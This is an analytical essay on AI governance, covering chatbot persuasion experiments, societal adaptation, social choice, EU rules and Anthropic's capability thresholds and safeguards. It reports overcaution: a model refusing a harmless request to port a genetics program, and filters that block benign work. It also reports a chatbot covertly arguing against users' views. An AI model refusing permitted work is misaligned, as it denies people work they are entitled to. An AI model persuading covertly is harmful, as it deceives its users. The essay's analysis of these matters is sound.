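Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right, but the comparison doesn't show that covert arguments are weaker than open ones, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise and its users may have seen far fewer arguments. A company willing to have its chatbot raise the topic might shift opinion more. A one-point shift would also matter in a close election if a very popular chatbot pushed all its users in the same direction. However, the decay Hackenburg and colleagues found suggests that much of the 21-point shift might not last either.

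### The objection from deployment

These results support a wider objection to ordering research by capability, which is that the effects of AI may depend much more on who deploys it, whom it reaches and which institutions constrain it than on how capable it is. If so, a study of capabilities examines the part of the process that is easiest to measure but matters least. On persuasion, for example, Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the ability may be hard to turn into meaningful influence.

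Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that persuasion in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost heavily. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing to the Republicans from the advertisements would be expected to produce the opposite error. When one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those contacted replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

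The response rate is the most useful of these figures, because it directly measures the step that the experiments skipped. The election result is much weaker evidence, because an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation and a party can lose for many reasons even if its advertising helps. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, none of which gained traction with a real audience. But researchers are more likely to know about operations that were caught, and a successful one might go unnoticed.

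A defender of ordering by capability can reply that evidence about capabilities arrives earlier. This matters because by the time an effect on society is plain, it may be too late to prevent it. For example, anyone could test whether chatbots were persuasive before the 2026 elections, but nobody could measure their effect on the elections in advance. Whittlestone and Clarke make a similar case for tracking AI progress. They think test results and the growing computing power used in training could have given early warning of recent language models.

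The reply is good, but it supports only a limited use of capability research. Persuasion experiments identified a danger worth watching but would have been a poor guide to its size. They may be most useful for showing what to measure next, such as how many people a persuasive system can reach and how long its effects last. The objection is also weaker against an ordering by effect, which can include laws, habits and institutions from the start, though researchers would still have to wait for evidence about many of them.

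### Adapting to a capability

People can also change deployment and institutions. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking its existence and spread as given. They divide the path to harm into five stages: developers create a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most policies for advanced AI target the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues expect these policies to become less effective as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. Restrictions on a capability also block its beneficial uses.

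Adaptation acts on the later stages, and Bernardi and colleagues illustrate it with election manipulation. Governments can deter harmful use by criminalizing it, and social media companies can require evidence that an account belongs to a human. If someone spreads false videos anyway, public awareness campaigns and tools that verify genuine content can prevent voters from believing them. If voters do believe them, an impartial investigation can limit the damage to public trust, and in extreme cases a government can rerun the election.

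This works less well for the kind of persuasion in the experiments. A false video can be identified, but a voter who changes their mind after a long conversation has not obviously been harmed, especially if the arguments were accurate. It would be hard to justify rerunning an election on those grounds, or even to prove what had happened. Measures that protect people before or during a conversation look more promising.

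Two studies support this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less if they know it intends to. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a little education about AI offers some protection. What people learn seems to matter, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. However, the operator of a covert chatbot has no reason to disclose anything. Education does not need the operator's cooperation, but someone has to reach the public with it.

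Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its consequences were widely understood. They recommend gathering information even before a system exists, to allow more time to respond. In one case, two US government research agencies invested in protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to become widely available. The agencies could see that the infrastructure needed better protection without knowing who would use the tools or against which targets.

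## From disputed trade-offs to decisions about AI

Laws and institutions can change how AI affects people, but someone has to decide what they should aim for, and a list of benefits and harms does not settle that. Nearly everyone wants longer lives and fewer catastrophic accidents, but Whittlestone and Clarke point out that the same development sometimes brings both a benefit and a risk.

Whittlestone and Clarke give three cases in which AI could bring both benefits and harms. Automating more of the economy could improve services and speed up growth, which could raise living standards across the world, but a few people might receive most of the gains while others lose their jobs. Applying AI to science could lengthen lives but also produce dangerous new technologies. Letting AI systems make decisions might solve problems that people have so far been unable to solve, while reducing human autonomy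 and people's understanding of the world.

Some of these conflicts are harder to resolve than others. A government can tax the gains from automation and share them out, so growth and equality conflict only to the extent that redistribution fails or slows growth. In science, it may be possible to let some researchers use a capability and keep it from others. The third conflict is the hardest to resolve because the benefit comes from giving up the decision.

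Evidence about which kinds of automation increase inequality most would reduce the disagreement but not end it. Whittlestone and Clarke expect younger people to give up privacy more readily than older people, and people in countries with strong welfare states to worry more about threats to equality. They cite no surveys for either prediction, and people in strong welfare states could easily worry less, since the state would protect them from the worst effects of losing a job.

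### Agreeing on a procedure

Whittlestone and Clarke do not expect ethicists to resolve these disagreements, and certainly not in time. They cite results from social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision, which show that an unambiguously best option exists only under strong assumptions.

For example, suppose three groups of equal size must decide whether to release an AI model with advanced biological abilities to everyone, release it only to vetted users, or ban it.

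| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists who want access | Release to everyone | Vetted users | Ban |
| Cautious officials | Vetted users | Ban | Release to everyone |
| Opponents of privileged access | Ban | Release to everyone | Vetted users |

The last group would prefer that nobody had the model, but thinks that if anyone does, everyone should. Whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer a different one, because two of the three groups prefer release to everyone over vetted access, two prefer vetted access over a ban, and two prefer a ban over release to everyone.

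The cycle could not arise if all three groups cared only about how open the release was, because none of them would then put the middle option last. But disputes about AI often involve several values at once, as this one involves safety and equality.

When people cannot agree on a decision, Whittlestone and Clarke suggest focusing on whether the process for making it is legitimate. They draw on Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who work on public health ethics. Health officials regularly have to refuse some people treatment that others receive, and Daniels and Sabin hold that people will see such decisions as legitimate only if, among other things, the process is open to public scrutiny, revision and appeal.

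People can also disagree about procedures. Whittlestone and Clarke acknowledge this in a footnote but think there is likely to be less disagreement about procedures. They offer no evidence for this, but it is somewhat plausible, because people who choose a procedure in advance do not know which side of later disputes they will be on, so they have a reason to want one that is fair to everyone.

It is much less plausible once people can predict the result. In the example, suppose the groups vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. The ban wins if the first vote is between release to everyone and vetted access, but release to everyone wins if the first vote is between vetted access and the ban. Anyone who noticed this would argue as hard about the order of the votes as about the model itself.

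The premise probably holds for minimum standards, since few people would openly defend a decision that came without reasons or any chance of appeal. But it probably fails for the question of who decides, because whether a company, its government or everyone affected should control a powerful model is nearly as divisive as how the model should be used. The standards of scrutiny, revision and appeal do not settle who should have that control.

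### Bans, access and computing power

Whittlestone and Clarke's first aim for governance is to enable benefits and limit harms, which includes banning some applications. Besides lethal autonomous weapons, they suggest a ban on building AI into nuclear command and control, where the risk of an accidental launch is out of proportion to any benefit. But bans are hard to agree on and define. The US government justified not prohibiting autonomous weapons partly by saying that China was unlikely to do so. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, Whittlestone and Clarke doubted that anyone could clearly determine which systems were "manipulative".

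The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept a ban on some manipulative uses but added conditions. The ban covers only systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This wording is more precise but still hard to apply. The chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views was clearly deceptive, but courts could take years to decide whether the small shift in opinion it caused distorted anyone's behaviour or harmed them significantly.

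Where a ban is impractical, developers can restrict access, for instance by withholding code or choosing their customers. Whittlestone and Clarke warn that this conflicts with the open sharing that helps others innovate. A recent case supports their warning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company released one model in two versions in June. Anyone could use Fable, but requests on some subjects went to a less capable model. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

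Anthropic expected Fable's safeguards to catch some harmless requests but to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. These interruptions affect some users much more than others, which the average doesn't show. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable to help rewrite a widely used genetics program in another programming language. Fable immediately rejected the request on safety grounds. Government restrictions can be even less precise. Patro recounts that three days after the launch, the US government barred Anthropic from offering either version to anyone who was not a US citizen. The company could not check every user's citizenship, so it withdrew the model from everybody until officials lifted the controls a couple of weeks later.

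Still, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Vetting based only on qualifications might have given them access.

Governments could also monitor who has access to large amounts of computing power, because training the most capable models requires so much of it. The EU's AI Act applies this idea: as adopted, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computing power is relatively easy to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it.

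All these measures limit harm. Whittlestone and Clarke also suggest that governments promote benefits by providing free computing power for socially useful applications and safety research.

### Assurance and early warning

The second aim is to get better at assessing and anticipating AI's effects. This includes assurance, meaning tests and other evidence that a system will behave acceptably. Whittlestone and Clarke wrote in 2022 that no proven methods of assurance existed for most AI systems. They called for standards that systems must meet before sale, especially for safety-critical uses, and for continued stress-testing afterwards, because nobody can foresee every way a system might fail.

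Structural harms need different methods, because a system that causes them is working as intended and may pass every test. Whittlestone and Clarke recommend anticipating these harms by asking a wider range of people about their concerns and by drawing on history and social science, which study how large changes happen without anyone intending them.

They also propose an early-warning system. Governments would track scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, along with the computing power, data and money going into AI. Fast-rising scores would show which abilities were improving, and growing inputs would suggest where more progress was likely. Officials could then prepare for new applications before companies launched them. Whittlestone and Clarke suggest, for example, that rising scores and large jumps in computing power could have signalled the advance in language models.

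The example is encouraging, but Whittlestone and Clarke chose it with hindsight. A fair test would also count the times when similar signals led to nothing important. The warning would also have shown only that models were getting better at language, not who would use them or for what.

Benchmarks can also mislead by measuring the wrong aspect of performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked each one repeatedly. The best five models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when models had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

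Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so these figures do not show how often models fail in ordinary use. Their distinction between a model's best performance and its reliability is more important. Someone trying to misuse a model can try repeatedly and needs only one good answer, so best performance matters most for misuse. Reliability matters far more for a system that runs a power grid. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. An early-warning system that tracked only the highest scores would be better at anticipating misuse than accidents.

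### Two British frameworks from 2023

The year after the chapter appeared, British officials and researchers tried to organise AI risks for policymakers. The UK Government Office for Science framed *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* around capability. It reasoned that a model's risks come from what the model can do and how people use it, so it matters less whether the model equals humans at every task.

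The office built five scenarios for 2030 by combining capability with four other uncertainties: who owns and can access AI, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. In one scenario, freely available AI agents surprise the world. In another, AI systems do what their operators expect, but unemployment and poverty rise. The office left new government measures out of all five so that officials could test their own proposals against each.

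The "AI disappoints" scenario is now the least plausible. In it, AI systems still struggle with complex reasoning in 2030 and usually need close supervision. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. One poor scenario does not seriously weaken the method, which was meant to avoid relying on a single forecast. The office also found that there were no agreed ways to measure the most dangerous characteristics, such as an ability to evade human oversight, which is an obstacle to any early-warning system.

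Whittlestone helped to write the other framework, a briefing from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, ordered risks neither by capability nor by effect but by the stage at which they arise:

- *Design, training and testing*, which can create privacy problems, security flaws and dangerous capabilities.
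- *Immediate deployment and use*, when accidents and misuse occur.
- *Longer-term deployment and diffusion*, when AI changes employment, inequality, public debate, relations between countries and the distribution of power.

Their principle was to deal with each risk as close to its source as possible. This ordering is more useful to a policymaker than the chapter's because each stage suggests who should act. Developers can test a model for dangerous capabilities before anyone else has it, while only a government can prepare for mass unemployment. Janjeva and colleagues were also more specific about bans. They wanted clear "red lines" against using autonomous AI agents in critical infrastructure, with humans in control of functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. The last stage is less distinctive, however, because it is really a list of effects and has the same problem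 of many possible causes.

### Capability thresholds

By 2026, some companies had adopted frameworks that require safety measures once a model reaches a given capability, even if no harm has occurred. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose skills are the main constraint on developing new ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1.

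In November the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the evidence at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Some of it came from exercises in which teams used the model to produce research reports. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often rated its ideas as more original than they were.

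These results concern experts, whereas the randomised trial tested novices. They are also weaker evidence than the trial's results, because participants and graders were estimating what people could have done without AI. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably had not crossed CB-2, but asks what score would have shown that it had. Unless the company specifies that score, it can decide each time that a new model's improvement over the last is not quite enough. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

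That doubt seems justified. The exercises show what particular teams could do with a model in a few days, and someone might later find a way around the model's weaknesses. A threshold is still better than no commitment, because outsiders can see what the company considers dangerous and dispute it. Mowshowitz disputes another of Anthropic's decisions, that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

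The company can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. Revising a flawed threshold is sensible, but it is hard to hold a company to rules that it writes, applies and revises itself.

### Scrutiny and participation

The third aim is to make decisions despite uncertainty and disagreement. When Whittlestone and Clarke wrote, they thought no legitimate procedures existed for deciding how to develop and use AI, since technology companies made many of the most important decisions without public or even government scrutiny. The remedies they suggested were public pressure, more technical expertise within governments, and laws that require transparency.

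The EU has gone furthest with the first. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let a public authority check a company's claims and overrule it. They do less for people outside the EU, and Whittlestone and Clarke were particularly concerned that less powerful countries had little influence.

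Elsewhere, scrutiny still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Anthropic's admission that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The case shows that a safeguard can be missing for a long time before outsiders hear of it, though not that any contractor asked for help with a weapon.

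Whittlestone and Clarke also want the public to take part in decisions. They cite a review of climate policy which found that participation increased engagement and understanding and led to better decisions. They would like more studies of what people hope for and fear from future AI, because consultations about existing systems may come too late to influence policy. They accept that public views must be combined with expert analysis.

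The biology safeguards suggest how the work could be divided. Members of the public are poorly placed to judge whether a model can replace a rare expert. But they could reasonably help decide how many harmless requests a company should block to prevent one dangerous answer, because that depends on how much they value new medicines and how much risk they will accept. In August Anthropic made that choice itself. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology.
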